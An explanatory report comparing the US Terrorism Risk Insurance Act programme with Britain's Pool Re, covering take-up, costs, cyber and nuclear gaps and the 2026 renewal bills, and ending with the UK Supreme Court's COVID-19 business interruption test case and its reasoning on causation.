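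The programme lapsed once, on 31 December 2014. The House had passed a renewal that month, but the Senate adjourned without voting on it after Senator Tom Coburn objected. The new Congress passed a renewal within days, and President Obama signed it on 12 January 2015. According to Insurance Journal (2015), the White House said it was disappointed by unrelated changes to financial derivatives rules that lawmakers had attached to the bill.

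The twelve days without a backstop did little visible damage, but they were a poor test of how insurers would manage without one, because nearly everyone expected Congress to act. A temporary backstop can also unsettle the market long before it expires. The Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, which represents commercial policyholders, told the Treasury that before the deadline its members had received policies with "springing exclusions", which would have ended terrorism cover partway through the policy if the Act expired.

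### Who buys the cover, and at what price

Terrorism cover became common again soon after the Act passed. Treasury studies found that 27 per cent of policies included it in 2003 and about 60 per cent by 2006. In 2025 the figure was 76 per cent, excluding workers' compensation, where the cover is compulsory.

Weighted by premium, which gives large businesses more influence, take-up of terrorism cover fell from 63 per cent in 2018 to 56 per cent in 2025. Weighted by the maximum that property policies would pay, it fell from 75 to 41 per cent, while take-up for liability insurance rose from 68 to 77 per cent. The Treasury cannot explain why property cover fell so far. An advisory committee of insurance experts has suggested that some buyers merely moved to a different type of insurer. If the fall is real, a major attack would leave much more damage uninsured than take-up measured by number of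 policies suggests.

Price does not seem to be the obstacle to buying terrorism cover. Insurers that charge for it add 2 to 3 per cent of the total premium on average, and policies accounting for about 31 per cent of premiums include it at no extra charge. Charges vary widely, however. In 2025 a policy that covered only terrorism, the kind that prominent targets tend to buy, cost $554 per $1 million of cover, compared with $27 for terrorism cover inside an ordinary policy. For workers' compensation, the charge ranged from 0.3 per cent of the premium in Vermont to 19 per cent in the District of Columbia.

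The broker Aon credits the programme with an 80 per cent fall in the price of property terrorism cover. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because insurers rebuilt their capital after 2001, consistent with Gron and Sykes's account, and the country has not suffered another attack on a similar scale. The Act's clearest achievement was making insurers offer cover that almost all of them had been trying to exclude.

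### Companies that insure themselves

A captive insurer is an insurance company that a business sets up to cover its own risks. In 2025, 647 captives sold terrorism cover under the programme. They earned 5 per cent of eligible premiums but could collect a far larger share of federal payments, because an insurer with little premium income has a small deductible.

The Treasury tests the programme by describing an imaginary attack and asking insurers what they would lose. The 2025 scenario was an attack in Newark, New Jersey. The participating captives, large American insurers and foreign insurers expected combined losses of about $1.5 billion. The Treasury would have paid $281 million, $276 million of it to captives. The large American insurers would have received nothing for their $560 million of losses, because no insurer's losses would have exceeded its deductible.

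Defenders of captives reply that these insurers cover more property in dangerous places, as well as risks that commercial insurers refuse, including nuclear and biological attacks. The Treasury agrees that captives have more exposure in high-risk cities, but attributes their larger payments mainly to their low deductibles. A business can in effect reach the federal layer cheaply by insuring itself, and every commercial policyholder pays the resulting surcharge. This is a weakness of tying the deductible to premiums instead of to the risk an insurer has taken on.

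### What the backstop costs

Official estimates of the budget cost of renewing the Act have ranged from several billion dollars to a small net saving. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) averages over many possible futures, most of them without a large attack, and counts surcharges as revenue. In 2007 it estimated that an early House bill, which would have extended the programme for fifteen years and included nuclear and biological attacks, would cost more than $8 billion over ten years. Congress passed a narrower version and required recoupment at 133 per cent, which helped meet budget rules against unfunded spending. In 2014 the CBO estimated that the Senate's renewal bill would slightly reduce deficits over ten years.

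The protection has a cost even if the program shows a saving on paper. A private reinsurer would charge every year for the capital behind it. In the earlier example of 10,000 policies struck together, that capital cost almost eight times the expected loss. The Treasury takes on a similar risk but collects nothing unless an attack happens. Even if it then recovered every dollar with a margin, insurers and their customers would have received years of protection for less than its market price.

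The Treasury estimates that insurers earned $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, not counting the $13.1 billion that captive insurers earned. They have paid very little in terrorism claims. The difference between premiums and claims does not measure the subsidy, because insurers would bear most or all of the loss from many plausible attacks. In the Newark exercise, insurers and their private reinsurers would have paid more than 80 per cent of the loss.

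It is also not obvious who gains from the subsidy. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, Brown, Cummins, Lewis and Wei (2004) studied how the share prices of insurers, and of industries that were supposed to benefit, such as banking, construction and property, moved as the Act went through Congress. The shares should have risen if investors expected the Act to benefit these firms, but the reaction was at best neutral and mostly negative. Insurers were losing the right to refuse terrorism cover, which may have cancelled out the value of free reinsurance. For the other industries, Brown et al. suggest that investors may have expected the Act to hold back better private solutions or to make generous relief less likely after an attack. These explanations are more tentative than the finding itself, because share prices also react to much other news.

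### Does it crowd out private insurers?

In 2005, Treasury Secretary John Snow told Congress that extending the Act in its existing form would hinder the growth of private capacity. He asked for a trigger of $500 million, but Congress chose a much lower one.

Private terrorism reinsurance has grown since 2005, when the Treasury put the market's capacity at $4 billion to $6 billion. In 2023, insurers other than captives reported buying $76.6 billion of reinsurance that would cover a single terrorist attack. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the later one adds up the limits in many separate contracts, and no single attack could use all of them. Still, growth on this scale is hard to reconcile with the view that the backstop has driven private reinsurers away.

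But most of this reinsurance supplements federal protection instead of replacing it. In 2025 about 69 per cent covered insurers' 20 per cent share of losses above their deductibles, where the Treasury pays the other 80 per cent. The Reinsurance Association of America told the Treasury that reinsurers commit this capital only because the backstop limits the worst outcomes. The association has an interest in keeping the programme, but its explanation is consistent with where the reinsurance is concentrated. However, in 2025 insurers also sold 3,865 terrorism policies that have no federal support and pay whether or not the Secretary certifies an attack. These brought in $212 million, about a quarter of all premiums for stand-alone terrorism policies. Private insurers will evidently carry some terrorism risk alone, but while the Act is in force, nobody can find out whether they would do so for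 every office tower and factory in the country.

### Moral hazard and the alternative of relief

The CBO has argued that cheap cover weakens the incentive to reinforce a building or put it somewhere safer. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Insurers face a version of it too. *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011) found that American insurers spread their terrorism exposure less widely than their ordinary property exposure. One would expect insurers worried about a single enormous attack to spread their terrorism exposure more widely.

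Terrorism complicates this objection because terrorists, unlike fires, can choose their targets. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2005), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, pointed out that when one owner fortifies a building, terrorists may attack a neighbour's instead. The owner's spending then moves the danger without reducing it, and a subsidy that discourages such spending can make the country as a whole better off. The argument applies to barriers and guards that divert an attacker, but not to sprinklers and stronger columns, which reduce the damage from an attack, or to stopping the attackers themselves.

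Another defence of the Act compares it with what Congress would do without it. In *The Impact on Federal Spending of Allowing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to Expire* (2014), LaTourrette and Clancy of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that the programme costs taxpayers little when there is no attack. They expected it to save taxpayers money after an attack of a size the country had already experienced, because more businesses would have insurance, fewer would need disaster relief, and the Treasury would recover its payments through surcharges. After a much larger attack, the government could spend less without the programme. The result depends on a guess about how generous Congress would be to uninsured businesses, but its response to September 11 makes it reasonable to expect substantial relief.

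This evidence suggests that most attacks would cost taxpayers little, and that the case for charging insurers nothing in advance is weak. A premium that varied with the risk would reduce the subsidy and give insurers a reason to spread their exposure. But it would also require the government to estimate the probability of terrorism, which insurers had said they could not do.

### Nuclear, biological and chemical attacks

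The Act covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, but it requires insurers to offer terrorism cover only for the kinds of damage that a policy otherwise includes. Most commercial property policies, for example, exclude nuclear contamination whatever the cause. An insurer can therefore comply with the Act and still leave a customer without cover for a radioactive "dirty bomb".

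The main exceptions are workers' compensation and, in some states, fire damage, which insurers still have to cover whatever the cause. An insurer with thousands of covered workers in one city centre will struggle to find reinsurance for that exposure.

The modelling company RMS has estimated that losses in the worst cases could reach $625 billion, far above the programme's $100 billion cap. If insurance covered all of those losses, the cap would limit claimants to 16% of what they lost. Congress could encourage more cover by paying a larger share, but it would then take on the part of terrorism risk that private insurers understand least.

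Several respondents to the Treasury's 2026 consultation did not regard the gap as a fault in the Act. Lloyd's of London noted that insurers exclude such damage even when terrorism is not the cause. The broker Marsh said that the market is improving and that several insurers now sell separate nuclear and biological policies, although reinsurance remains scarce in the largest cities.

### Cyberterrorism

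The 2002 Act does not mention cyberattacks, but in 2016 the Treasury confirmed that the programme applies to cyber cover in any eligible type of policy, including silent cover. Some cyber insurance is still outside the programme because insurers write it as professional liability, which the programme excludes. The Treasury estimates that this is 11 per cent of the market, but thinks the figure is probably too low.

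Certification is a more serious problem, because most cybercriminals want money, and a ransom attack is not an attempt to coerce the public or influence the government. A foreign state might have such a motive, but investigators can take months to identify the attackers, who may be criminals whom a government merely tolerates. The Act bars certification only in a war that Congress has declared, but many cyber policies exclude state-backed attacks much more broadly. A business could therefore suffer a certified attack and find that its own policy does not cover it. *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* (Snape, 2026) warns brokers that such exclusions can leave clients exposed even with the federal programme in place.

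The Treasury's 2026 exercise shows that cyber losses from an attack could far exceed physical ones. The scenario was an attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, that also disrupted cloud services hosted there, causing losses for customers who had nothing in common except their cloud provider. Insurers put the damage to property and workers at about $1.6 billion and the cyber losses at $12.9 billion. The Treasury would have paid roughly $4.8 billion, nearly half of it to captive insurers, and would have had to recover 140 per cent of that amount.

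The office also modelled a ransomware worm that spreads through a widely used operating system. Across the policies of 61 insurers, it estimated no losses in a 1-in-50 year, $3.3 billion in a 1-in-100 year and $49 billion in a 1-in-1,000 year. These estimates do not account for policy exclusions or private reinsurance, so they overstate what insurers would pay. They are also based on very little experience, since no worm has yet caused insured losses on that scale.

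In May 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think-tank, proposed a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber risk. It argued that private reinsurers cannot resolve the build-up of correlated losses, and that most cyberattacks on American companies could never qualify as terrorism. AEGIS, an insurer owned by energy companies, also supported a separate backstop. State insurance regulators disagreed, arguing that the cyber market is still developing and has not suffered the broad shortage that followed September 11. American cyber premiums grew by nearly 11 per cent in 2025, according to the rating agency Fitch. That growth supports the regulators' view of ordinary cyber cover, but it is much weaker evidence about cover for catastrophic attacks, which insurers increasingly exclude.

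### The bills of 2026

Congress did not take up the cyber idea in its main renewal bills. The House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend the terrorism programme to the end of 2034 (APPA, 2026). Its bill kept the loss-sharing terms but changed the certification process, and lawmakers slightly loosened the new timetable at the Treasury's request. The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026).

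Rosanes (2026) reported in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that the House and Senate versions of the TRIA extension both run for seven more years but differ on key thresholds. Neither could become law until the two chambers agreed on one text. Congress appears to have lost interest in moving still more of the risk to insurers. The actuarial analyst Cameron Hermann notes in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* that lawmakers defeated amendments that would have done so.

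Insurers' trade groups urged Congress to settle the differences before the end of 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *Insurers press Congress to settle TRIA differences before year-end*), although the existing Act does not expire until the end of 2027. A one-year policy that starts after 1 January 2027 will still be running when the Act expires. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association had told the Treasury that insurers would begin to exclude terrorism from such policies if Congress had not acted.

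## Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer

Britain created a government backstop for terrorism insurance nine years before the United States did. Insurers pay for it every year, whether or not there is an attack.

The scheme dates from a bombing campaign in England by the Provisional IRA, which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 10 April 1992 an IRA bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange, a shipping market in the City of London, and killed three people. At the time, commercial property policies normally covered terrorism. But reinsurers refused to keep covering it when their contracts came up for renewal at the end of the year, and insurers announced that they would exclude it too.

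In December 1992 the government agreed to back a new reinsurer. On 24 April 1993, before Parliament had passed the necessary law, a second bomb devastated Bishopsgate, a few streets from the Baltic Exchange. Parliament passed the law in May. HM Treasury's *HMT review of Pool Re* gives the reinsurers' withdrawal as the reason for the scheme, so the sequence was much the same as in New York eight years later.

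The new company, Pool Re, is a mutual, owned by its customers. It has more than 100 members, including ordinary insurers, captives and Lloyd's syndicates. It reinsures them for terrorist damage to commercial property in England, Wales and Scotland, and for the income that businesses lose as a result. Unlike the American programme, it does not cover liability or workers' compensation.

Pool Re has to accept every risk that meets its rules, however large, so that its members can give full terrorism cover to any client who asks for it. If members could choose which risks to pass on, they would keep the terrorism risk on warehouses in small towns and send Pool Re the towers in the City, a problem called adverse selection. Pool Re's *Note for Members on changes to Scheme Documents* (2024) says Pool Re protects itself against this by requiring members to pass on all their terrorism business.

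### What counts as terrorism

As in the United States, the finance ministry decides whether an event qualifies. The 1993 law requires a link between the attackers and an organisation that tries to overthrow or influence a government by force or violence. In a letter to Pool Re with updated guidance on this definition, HM Treasury (2025) confirmed that one person acting alone can commit an act of terrorism and that the scheme may cover a hoax, but the link to an organisation is still necessary. The scheme would presumably not cover an attack by someone with a private grievance and no such link.

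The Treasury used the definition after arsonists burned ambulances and damaged a synagogue in Golders Green, north London, on 23 March 2026. It certified the attack as terrorism on 14 April, whereas the US Treasury never announced a decision on the Boston Marathon bombing. Pool Re paid nothing because the claim was well within the insurer's own retention. Certification is bad for businesses without terrorism cover, and after the Boston bombing it would have been bad for shops there without it.

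### Who pays for an attack

Pool Re's latest annual report (2026) sets out the order in which each party pays for losses. At the end of March 2026, £13.1 billion was available to pay claims before Pool Re would need the Treasury's loan. Members' retentions rose and a second catastrophe bond took effect on 1 April, so the figures below use the terms in force from that date.

Each member chooses how much loss it will bear in a year before it can claim on Pool Re, and from April 2026 these retentions totalled £536 million. Pool Re then pays from its investment fund until members' losses reach £700 million.

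For the part of a loss between £700 million and £1 billion, two £100 million catastrophe bonds each pay a third, and the fund pays the remaining third. The bonds pay investors 5.9 and 5.5 per cent a year on top of a basic interest rate. Pool Re used to issue a new bond only when the old one matured, according to Artemis, a trade publication. Because the two current bonds end on different dates, it no longer has to replace all of this cover at once.

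Pool Re's retrocession, the reinsurance it buys for itself, starts at £1 billion. In March 2026 it bought £2.75 billion of this cover from 65 reinsurers for three years. The cover includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks (Gallin, 2026, *Pool Re finalises renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement*). In 1992, many of these firms' predecessors refused to reinsure terrorism at all.

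If losses exceed £3.75 billion, Pool Re uses the rest of its fund, then £2.37 billion that it has paid to the Treasury in premiums and is entitled to draw on. After that, the Treasury must lend it whatever it needs.

The table follows two imaginary attacks through these layers, assuming that each uses up every member's retention.

| Who pays, in order | £3bn attack (£bn) | £15bn attack (£bn) |
|---|---|---|
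| Members' retentions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pool Re's fund, on losses below £1bn | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Catastrophe bonds | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Retrocession | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| The rest of Pool Re's fund | 0 | 7.18 |
| Premiums already paid to the Treasury | 0 | 2.37 |
| Treasury loan | 0 | 1.70 |

Insurers, reinsurers and bond investors would pay more than 90 per cent of the £3 billion loss, which would barely reduce Pool Re's fund. In practice the fund would pay somewhat more, because members with few policies in the damaged district would not use up their retentions.

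Pool Re counts the £2.37 billion among the resources that protect taxpayers, but UK Parliament's *Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act 1993* (1993) sends payments from the scheme into the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account, where they are not set aside for claims. After an attack, the Treasury would have to raise the money through taxes or borrowing, just as it would for a loan. On that view, taxpayers' money is first at risk when losses reach about £10.9 billion, although taxpayers have had the premiums in the meantime.

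### The price of the guarantee

Pool Re pays the Treasury half of the premiums it collects, plus a quarter of its annual surplus. In the year to March 2026 it collected £263.7 million in premiums and owed the Treasury £233.1 million, made up of £131.9 million from premiums and £101.2 million from the surplus. Members can receive a dividend equal to the Treasury's share of the surplus.

Retrocession cost a further £52 million that year and the catastrophe bond £7 million. Pool Re therefore spent more on its own protection than it earned in premiums. It still made a profit of £305 million after tax, because the fund it had built up over three decades with few claims made £493 million in investment gains.

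It is hard to say whether £233 million is a fair price, because nobody else sells unlimited terrorism cover. As a rough comparison, the first year of the retrocession costs £46.4 million, or 1.7 per cent of the £2.75 billion that the reinsurers have put at risk. At that rate, £233 million would buy about £14 billion of cover. Cover that starts above £10 billion ought to be cheaper per pound, because it is much less likely to pay out.

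The Treasury would break even on average if there were a 1 per cent chance each year that it would lend £23 billion and recover none of it. That assumption is pessimistic, though not absurd for a nuclear or biological attack on London. The formula also isn't directly tied to the risk, so if Pool Re's shares and bonds do well, the guarantee costs more even if the danger of terrorism hasn't changed.

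### Charging before or after an attack

Businesses end up paying under both the British and American systems, but different businesses pay in each. In Britain, those that buy terrorism cover pay for it even in years without an attack. The United States imposes its surcharge after an attack, including on businesses that did not exist when it happened. An American firm that closes before an attack therefore pays nothing for the federal protection it had.

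Collecting premiums in advance also lets a reinsurer charge more for a tower in the City of London than for a warehouse in Wales. Unlike a flat surcharge after the event, this pricing gives insurers a reason to spread their exposure and owners a reason to improve their security.

An advance premium is hard to set because it depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. If the premium is too high, fewer businesses buy cover and the pool builds up money it may never need. If it is too low, the pool runs out of money. A surcharge doesn't require this guess because it is set after the losses have occurred.

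Advance premiums build a fund, which is their most obvious advantage. Pool Re held £7.4 billion at the end of March 2026 and could start paying claims without asking the government to borrow. The money also earns a return, which was 6.9 per cent that year. But a fund grows slowly. A new pool that collected £264 million a year and paid nothing out would need 28 years to reach £7.4 billion, or about 19 if it earned 4 per cent a year.

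A new pool therefore needs government backing most in its first years, when it has collected almost nothing. The Treasury's terms allow for this, because Pool Re owes it premiums only while Pool Re's own fund exceeds £1 billion. Even when Pool Re doesn't draw on the guarantee, the PRA sets its capital requirement at zero because the Treasury's money is available. An ordinary reinsurer could not cover the same £2.3 trillion of property and business income with no capital requirement.

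The choice between the two methods matters less if a huge attack comes early, because in either case the state supplies the cash and businesses repay some of it later. The difference grows with each year without a major attack, as the British pool accumulates money and the American programme does not.

### Each surprise widens the cover

Pool Re initially covered damage from fire and explosion, which suited the recent truck bomb attacks. The September 11 attacks made this cover look too narrow, so in 2002 the government and insurers extended it to nearly all causes of physical damage, including chemical, biological and nuclear contamination. They excluded damage caused by hacking and computer viruses.

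That exclusion became harder to defend as internet-connected computers came to control more buildings and factories. If terrorists started a fire by hacking, a business might have no cover under either its cyber policy or its terrorism policy. From 2018 Pool Re covered physical damage caused by "remote digital interference". Unlike Pool Re's other extensions, this one came before terrorists had caused a large loss in this way.

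The next gap appeared in June 2017, when three men attacked people at London Bridge and Borough Market with a van and knives. The attack did little damage to property, but police closed the area while they investigated, and the market did not reopen for eleven days. Most traders could not claim for the income they lost, because business interruption policies generally required physical damage.

Pool Re could not cover income lost when no property was damaged, because the 1993 Act allowed the government to reinsure only property damage and its consequences. Parliament amended the Act in 2019, and Pool Re then began to reinsure these losses, known as non-damage business interruption.

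Few businesses seem to have bought this cover, and Pool Re has since cut the price to its members by 60 per cent. Private reinsurers remain wary of it. The 2026 retrocession includes non-damage cover for the first time, but only up to £25 million, less than 1 per cent of the total. Their caution is understandable, because a police cordon or a credible threat can shut a much larger area than a bomb damages.

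Private insurers usually respond to a surprise by excluding the peril. Pool Re has repeatedly extended its cover instead, which it can do because the Treasury bears the extreme losses. But it has not been much better than private insurers at foreseeing which cover businesses would need. The traders in Borough Market, for example, got nothing from the change that Parliament made two years after the attack there.

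### The 2022 review and the new treaty

The Treasury reviews the scheme every five years. When it began the latest review in 2020, it asked whether the split of risk between the state and private firms was still right, according to HM Treasury's *HMT launches review of Pool Reinsurance Limited*. The Office for National Statistics had just classified Pool Re as part of central government. Pool Re's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) attributes the classification to the possibility that an attack could cost more than the roughly £10 billion then available, leaving the Treasury to pay the rest.

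The review, which ended in 2022, extended the unlimited guarantee for another five years and lowered premiums. HM Treasury's *Pool Re to offer cheaper premiums and unlimited guarantee extended* put the overall cut at 20 per cent. Pool Re reports an average cut of 14 per cent, with cuts of up to 30 per cent outside cities. The review also led to a new way for insurers to buy reinsurance, which took effect on 1 April 2025.

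Under the old system, an insurer declared each property it wanted to reinsure and worked out the premium from Pool Re's manual. This was manageable for an office tower, but the paperwork for a hairdresser's shop could cost more than the cover was worth.

An insurer now reports all its exposure once a year and pays a single price for the whole portfolio. It gets an excess-of-loss treaty, like those insurers already use for storms and floods. The retention applies to its terrorism losses for the whole year, and each member chooses its own. A member can set a different retention for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber attacks, which it may understand less well than bombs. The treaty did not change the unlimited guarantee or the Treasury's power to certify attacks.

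Members have used this freedom to keep more of the risk. Their combined retentions rose from £275 million before the change to £452 million in the first year and £536 million in the second, which is still small compared with the fund. The increase was voluntary, so it is fairly good evidence that private insurers had been willing to bear more risk than the old scheme required.

### What the record proves

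Since 1993 Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 certified events, or £1.68 billion in March 2025 prices, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–2025* (2025). The inflation-adjusted figure is so much higher because most of the claims are old. In the nine years before April 2025, Pool Re had one claim, for £787,000. It has never drawn on the Treasury's guarantee.

Taxpayers have done well so far. They have received £2.37 billion in premiums, almost four times what Pool Re has paid in claims, without adjusting for inflation. Members have also received £597 million in dividends since 2016. The scheme restored cover that reinsurers had withdrawn and has kept it available for more than thirty years.

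The unused guarantee is much weaker evidence about the design. If all 13 losses had occurred in the same year under the 2026 terms, they would not have used up the retrocession, and most of the fund would have been untouched. Almost any sensible arrangement would have survived them. Britain has been fortunate, and its police and security services have presumably helped to limit the losses.

An attack as costly as September 11 would empty Pool Re's fund and require the Treasury to lend it nearly £17 billion. The property damage and business interruption in those attacks cost about $38 billion in 2024 prices, or roughly £30 billion, and Pool Re's layers would pay the first £13.3 billion. Repaying the loan would take all of Pool Re's premium income, £264 million a year, for more than 60 years, even with no interest and no new claims.

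The Treasury would then have to accept a loss or demand much higher premiums from businesses that had just been through a disaster. Its agreement with Pool Re provides for repayment but leaves the circumstances partly to negotiation. So for losses of this size, nobody has decided in advance how much taxpayers will finally bear under either the British or the American scheme.

Critics can therefore reasonably argue that the fund is too big or that it is too small. It is far larger than any loss Pool Re has paid. Most of it would be used only if losses exceeded £3.75 billion, which has never happened, and members might reasonably ask for more of it back. Yet the fund would cover only about a quarter of the losses from an attack on the scale of September 11. How large it should be depends on the probability of very large attacks, which nobody knows.

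The reinsurers' return is more informative. They now cover up to £2.75 billion of British terrorism losses, and their risk-adjusted price fell 14 per cent in 2026. A temporary shortage of capital may partly explain why they withdrew in 1992, but if it were the only cause, the state could probably have withdrawn its support by now. It is unknown how much they would cover if the Treasury did not stand behind Pool Re for larger losses, because Pool Re has never had to buy reinsurance without that support.

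### Small firms without cover

The scheme's clearest failure is among small and medium-sized businesses. In a 2025 consultation with insurers, Pool Re found that 19 out of 20 of these businesses have no terrorism cover in their commercial policies. In the United States, about three-quarters of eligible policies include it. The two figures measure slightly different things, but that can hardly explain such a wide gap.

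Price may be one reason. Pool Re's premiums are about £115 for each £1 million it reinsures, before insurers add their own costs. American businesses pay an average of $27 per $1 million for terrorism cover included in an ordinary policy. The comparison favours the American programme because its backstop is free, and British buyers may own more property that terrorists would choose to attack. Still, half of the British premium goes straight to the Treasury, and some of that cost must reach customers.

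How insurers sell terrorism cover probably matters more. An American insurer has to offer it with the policy. A British insurer normally leaves it out and adds it on request, so a café owner has to know that terrorism is excluded, ask for a price and decide it's worth paying. Many owners don't realise they are uninsured. Before 1993, their policies would have included the cover automatically.

In April 2026 Pool Re began offering insurers a discount if they include terrorism cover as standard in policies for small firms, at little or no extra cost to the customer. Luckham (2026) reported the launch in *Pool Re pushes SME terror cover with steep discounts*, an article in the trade magazine Insurance Post. The new treaty makes this practical because insurers no longer have to declare every shop separately. Small firms can also now buy non-damage terrorism cover without having similar cover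 for other perils.

Pool Re expects insurers to need six to nine months to change their systems after deciding to take part. In the July 2026 report, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer was still looking forward to the first insurer taking part.

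## The UK test case on COVID-19 business interruption

Most British businesses, like the Borough Market traders in 2017, had no cover for business interruption unless it resulted from property damage. Some had policies with extensions, which are extra clauses that pay for certain interruptions without damage, such as those caused by an outbreak of disease. In March 2020 the government ordered pubs, restaurants, theatres, gyms and most shops to close because of COVID-19. Businesses claimed under these extensions, and insurers refused thousands of the claims.

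The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, took the dispute to court in June 2020. Many policyholders were small firms whose claims were worth less than the cost of a long lawsuit, and a business with no income could not wait years for a ruling.

### Twenty-one sample policies

The FCA used the Financial Markets Test Case Scheme, which lets a court rule on a question of general importance without waiting for a particular customer to sue. Eight insurers agreed to take part: Arch, Argenta, Ecclesiastical, Hiscox, MS Amlin, QBE, RSA and Zurich. The court considered a sample of 21 of their policy wordings. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021) includes an estimate that the outcome could also affect some 700 types of policy, sold by more than 60 insurers to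 370,000 policyholders.

The FCA filed its claim on 9 June. Two judges heard the case over eight days in July and ruled on 15 September. The appeal skipped the Court of Appeal, and the Supreme Court gave its judgment on 15 January 2021, just over seven months after the case began, compared with almost six years for the World Trade Center litigation. The courts could work this quickly because they decided only what the wordings meant, and the two sides had largely agreed the facts. Each business still had to prove its own loss, and policies with different wording would need separate cases.

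The FCA reported that the High Court found cover in 12 of the 21 policy types. The six insurers that had issued those policies appealed on 11 of the 12 types. The FCA appealed on several points it had lost.

### What the clauses said

The dispute concerned four kinds of clause.

| Clause | What it does | Example from the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Pays if a notifiable disease occurs at the premises or within a set distance | RSA: within 25 miles |
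| Prevention of access | Pays if a public authority's action stops or hinders use of the premises | Arch: government action or advice in an emergency likely to endanger life |
| Hybrid | Pays only if there is both a disease and a restriction | Hiscox: the business cannot use its premises because of restrictions that follow an outbreak |
| Trends | Adjusts last year's figures to estimate what the business would otherwise have earned | Hiscox: the result "if the damage had not occurred" |

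RSA's disease clause was part of an extension that also covered vermin, defective drains, and murder or suicide at the premises. The extension paid for at most three months.

A notifiable disease is one that doctors must report to the authorities. England's list contained 31 of them, including cholera, plague and SARS, before the government added COVID-19 on 5 March 2020. Because the list could grow, the definition took in new diseases automatically, much as an all-risks policy takes in new causes of loss. This was not quite silent cover, because the insurers had expressly agreed to cover disease, but their agreement extended to diseases that nobody had yet discovered.

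### "It would have happened anyway"

The insurers' main defence was about causation, since they could hardly deny that COVID-19 was a notifiable disease or that people near most of their customers had caught it. Lawyers usually test whether one event caused another by asking whether the second would have happened "but for" the first. The insurers argued that if a business would have lost the same income without any local cases, those cases did not cause its loss.

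The facts suited this argument. A circle with a radius of 25 miles covers a little under 2,000 square miles, and about 20 such circles cover England. The judges accepted that the government would probably have imposed the same national lockdown even if there had been no cases inside one circle, so under this argument the insurer of a business there would owe nothing.

But every insurer could make the same argument about its own circle. Together the 20 circles contained almost every case in England, yet by this reasoning no circle's cases had caused the lockdown. The cover would also have paid out for a small outbreak that led to local restrictions, but not once the disease had spread across the country. Lord Briggs, one of the five Supreme Court judges, said such cover would be "illusory" just when policyholders might have needed it most.

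### Twenty people and a bus

The High Court had avoided this problem by reading the clause generously. It held that once a single case occurred within 25 miles, the policy covered the effects of COVID-19 wherever the other cases were. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main Supreme Court judgment, thought the words could not mean that. They reasoned that an "occurrence" is something that happens at a particular time and place, so each person's illness was a separate occurrence. The policy therefore covered only the effects of illnesses within the 25 miles.

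The insurers had won that point, and the case now depended on whether a few local illnesses could count as a cause of a national lockdown. The judges agreed that the "but for" test gives the right answer in the vast majority of cases. It fails when two or more causes would each have been enough on their own. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, the test implies that neither caused the loss.

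The judges' best-known illustration, adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, has 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient. If the "but for" test were a minimum requirement, nobody would have caused the bus to fall. The judges found it more sensible to treat every push as a cause, and they treated cases of COVID-19 in the same way. The government had acted on information about all the cases in the country, so each case that had occurred by then was an equally effective cause of its actions.

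The bus example is not enough to settle the matter, because each of the 20 people supplied a noticeable share of the force, whereas Lord Briggs put the number of COVID-19 cases at something approaching a million or even more. The judges accepted that no general rule determines whether a contribution as small as a single case counts as a cause. In insurance, they said, the answer depends on what risks the insurer agreed to cover.

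The judges therefore considered what the parties to the contract could have meant. Anyone who buys or sells cover for infectious disease knows that an outbreak will not stop 25 miles from a shop and that the authorities will respond to the whole outbreak. The parties could not sensibly have meant cases outside that radius to cancel the cover for cases inside it. English law already required an insurer to pay when a covered cause and an uncovered one together produced a loss, unless the policy expressly excluded the uncovered one. An insurer that did not want to pay when the disease was also spreading outside the radius could have written that exclusion into the policy.

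QBE's barrister proposed another test of causation, weighing all the cases inside the circle against all those outside it. Under that test, the outside cases would have far outweighed the local ones almost everywhere. The court replied that the policies did not specify how large the local share had to be, whether 40 per cent, 30 per cent or less. A business could also lose its cover just because a few more people fell ill outside the circle.

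When MS Amlin's barrister asked about an infected passenger crossing the area on a train, the judges answered that someone who merely passed through, without contact with anyone living there, would not count as an occurrence. Otherwise one case within the area was enough. A radius normally limits an insurer's losses, but in this pandemic it excluded hardly anyone. The only exceptions Lord Briggs could think of were the Isles of Scilly and possibly parts of the Western Isles of Scotland.

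All five judges agreed on the result, but Lord Briggs and Lord Hodge would also have kept the High Court's simpler reading, partly because an ordinary policyholder would be unlikely to conclude that they were covered by reasoning that their loss had a million equal causes.

### One restaurant, one local case

Suppose a restaurant with no takeaway service has an insurance policy with a disease clause like RSA's. On 20 March 2020, a resident of a village 20 miles away has undiagnosed COVID-19. The clause requires only that the person has the disease. That evening, the Prime Minister tells restaurants to close.

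The restaurant took £200,000 in the same three months of 2019. Its star chef had already arranged to leave for another job, which would have cut its takings by 10 per cent, so it could have expected £180,000. It takes nothing while closed. It normally keeps 60 per cent of its takings as gross profit, after paying for food and other costs that stop when it shuts. Its loss is 60 per cent of £180,000, or £108,000.

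The restaurant would have received nothing on the insurers' argument, because the villager's illness made no difference to the lockdown. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, it can claim the whole £108,000, because the illness was one of the causes of the closure. The thousands of other cases do not reduce the claim, but the chef's departure does, because it had nothing to do with the pandemic. The policy's three months of cover run out in June, so the restaurant bears the losses from the last two weeks of the closure.

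### Orders, advice and half-closed shops

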